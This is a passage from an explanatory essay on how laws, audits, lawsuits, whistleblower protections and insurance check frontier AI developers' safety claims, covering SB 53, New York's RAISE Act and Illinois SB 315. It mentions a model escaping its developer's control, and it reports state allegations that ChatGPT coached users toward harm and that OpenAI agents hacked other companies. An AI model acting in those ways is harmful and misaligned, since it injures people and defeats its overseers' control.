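The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models and risks from models used internally. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators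 were involved.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a self-rating but doesn't require anyone outside the company to check it. A developer could apparently satisfy the duty to report outsiders' involvement by saying there was none. The state can, however, sue over a false self-rating.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law. According to Latham & Watkins' comparison of the state laws, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), New York has the same thresholds as California and also requires frameworks and reports on new models. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. Like California, New York makes developers publish a self-rating but doesn't require an audit to test it.

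From January 1, 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor's report must describe any material failure to comply and assess the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

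Lawyers describe the scope of this audit differently. Latham & Watkins write that it covers compliance with the whole act, but DLA Piper (2026) limits it to the section on frameworks. On the narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether a company had reported its incidents. On either reading, the audit tests compliance, so Larch could still pass by deleting promises from its framework, although it would have to publish the new version and justify the change.

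AI developers can sign a European Union code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The final version, from July 2025, asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for large-scale risks. It exempts models that are at least as safe as one already assessed, and companies that have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. These evaluations check some of what developers claim about their models, but according to Homewood and colleagues, the third draft recommended that companies assess for themselves whether they follow their own frameworks.

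The European code also covers more kinds of harm than the California and New York laws. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that the code partially covers harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which the two state laws leave out.

### California's rule on false statements

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A model could do so by helping someone build a weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control.

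If Larch says it keeps 18 of its 20 commitments but keeps only 12, it has probably made a false statement that the rule prohibits. But the rule exempts statements "made in good faith and ... reasonable under the circumstances". If Larch's staff had investigated properly and still reached the wrong answer, the company would probably owe nothing, and the error could continue. If nobody had investigated, the belief might be sincere but would hardly be reasonable. The rule therefore punishes deliberate exaggeration and gives companies a reason to check their claims before making them, but it does little to correct a mistaken view shared by careful people.

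Claims to outrank competitors are harder to challenge. "Likely the best-aligned frontier model" describes a model's general behaviour, much of which is unrelated to catastrophic risk, and the word "likely" makes the claim harder to prove false. Anthropic's claim to have run "the most comprehensive set of safety evaluations" is more open to challenge because it might count as a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, but a court would still have to decide what "comprehensive" means.

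The penalties are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A separate analysis by the California State Assembly lists the good-faith exemption among the bill's amendments. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a rival or customer who spots a false claim has to persuade the state to act.

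### Suing a developer over its safety claims

Developers face larger risks from older laws, such as consumer protection laws. On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in their own courts. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit. They also allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and has coached users to harm themselves or others, and they blame OpenAI for agents that hacked into other companies.

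Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Florida had already sued in June, claiming that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

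In its reply, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI again compared itself with its rivals, calling its protections for different age groups "industry-leading" and saying that many rival products had nothing like them. It added that no system can be perfect. All of this could be true even if the states are right, because a company can protect teenagers better than its rivals do and still mislead the public about its testing. The Associated Press also reported that Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, had found that some protections in OpenAI's product for teenagers did not work as intended.

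These are allegations, and many may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced that product. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, which may make the cases look political. But a lawsuit, unlike a scorecard, can force a company to hand over internal documents. If those showed that OpenAI's private assessments were less favorable than its public ones, that would suggest promotion rather than sincere error.

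The possible cost is also much higher than under SB 53. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media. That case concerned a different product and far more states, so it doesn't predict what OpenAI might pay.

Anthropic's stock listing also gives investors grounds to sue. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive. For later statements, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Courts often dismiss vague boasts as "puffery", so it would be much harder to sue over a phrase like the filing's "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility" than over a false statement that an outside evaluator had tested a particular model. Investors can recover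 only what a false statement cost them, so securities law does little about a safety failure that never affects the share price.

### Employees who report problems, and insurers

Employees may know that a safety claim is false before an auditor does. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action without the report.

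SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. Other staff can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations. SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists, so the sources who told Mills about their doubts could not rely on it for those conversations. Whistleblowers are well placed to reveal that a company knew its safety claims were exaggerated, but they can't report a danger that nobody inside has noticed.

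Insurers have a financial reason to find out how safe a developer is, because they lose money if they misjudge it. An insurer that covered several developers could charge the riskier ones more, and its premiums would in effect rank them by safety. Something similar already happens in nuclear power, where evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) affect operators' insurance premiums. But *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that some insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from coverage because they can't estimate them. It predicts that insurance will work best for ordinary losses from using AI, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing new models.

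### Arguments against audits and disclosure rules

The simplest objection to audits is their cost. A $1 million audit would take at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue, but it would also take up the time of safety staff, lawyers and managers. Homewood and colleagues accept that smaller companies might not be able to afford a review. A voluntary system would also penalise the companies that joined it. Illinois avoids much of both problems by requiring audits of every large developer and exempting small ones.

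Audits could also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure seems to cover all third parties, so it doesn't show how often auditors cause leaks. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping documents on site and recording who reads them, and Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions will slow auditors down, but they are better than refusing access, since banks and defence contractors already let outsiders inspect sensitive systems.

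A more serious worry is that audits will become box-ticking. Companies tend to aim for whatever an auditor measures, and standards that take years to write can't keep up with models that change within months. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends fixed goals, flexible methods, and freedom for auditors to widen an investigation when they find something unexpected. This discretion makes auditors' independence more important.

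The Illinois law does too little to keep auditors independent. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. But the developer still hires and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules, so an auditor could attract more business by being lenient. Reports in Gujarat became more honest when auditors were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and checked by repeat audits, but Latham & Watkins' account of the Illinois law mentions none of these measures. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a non-profit body, with standards approved by the government, inspect auditors, perhaps by having others repeat some of their work, and remove the credentials of bad ones. It also cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue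 from a few large clients.

There may also be too few auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Accountants may lack technical knowledge, and AI experts may lack audit experience or own shares in the developers. Illinois has until 2028 to solve this. If it doesn't, developers may have to choose among a few firms that all depend on them.

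The hardest objection to answer is that liability will make companies say less. A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that a company worried about making a false statement will avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Candid admissions in system cards would then be among the first disclosures companies dropped. The states' suits against OpenAI could strengthen the incentive to say less, because they cite hacking by its agents that the company itself had publicly described.

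Companies can't go completely silent, because SB 53 requires them to publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Its good-faith exemption also protects honest mistakes. But the law doesn't require the long, frank discussions of failed tests that some developers now publish voluntarily. A law could protect those discussions by treating a prompt admission as a reason to reduce a penalty. If developers said less about their safety practices, they would make fewer inflated claims, but outsiders would have less evidence with which to judge any developer.

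### Which errors each check can correct

A developer can be wrong about how good its practices are or where it ranks. It can also choose a definition of safety that suits it, or make promotional claims its own staff don't believe. The entries below are inferences from how each check works, because there is too little evidence on developers to measure the checks' effects.

| Check | Level | Rank | Choice of definition | Promotion |
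|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders run the same tests on several developers' models | Only for the behaviour they test | Yes, for that behaviour | Yes, if outsiders choose the tests | Yes, for claims about those results |
| Review of compliance with a developer's own framework, including the Illinois audit | Yes, for promises kept | No, because each company makes different promises | No, because the developer wrote the promises | Yes, if the findings are public |
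| Audit of the whole company | Yes, most reliably at the higher levels of assurance | Only if auditors judge rivals by the same criteria | Yes, if outsiders set the criteria | Yes, if the findings are public |
| Laws that require publication, such as SB 53 | A little, by giving companies a reason to check | A little, by making companies easier to compare | Partly, by listing subjects to cover | Partly, through penalties for false statements |
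| Lawsuits by states and investors | Only after a dispute, and slowly | Rarely, because claims about rank are usually vague | No | Yes, for specific false claims |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for problems staff already know about | Rarely, because few staff have seen inside a rival | No | Yes |
| Insurance | Partly, if insurers inspect before they offer cover | Yes, if one insurer sets prices for several developers | Yes, because the insurer decides what counts | A little, because insurers have reason to doubt boasts |
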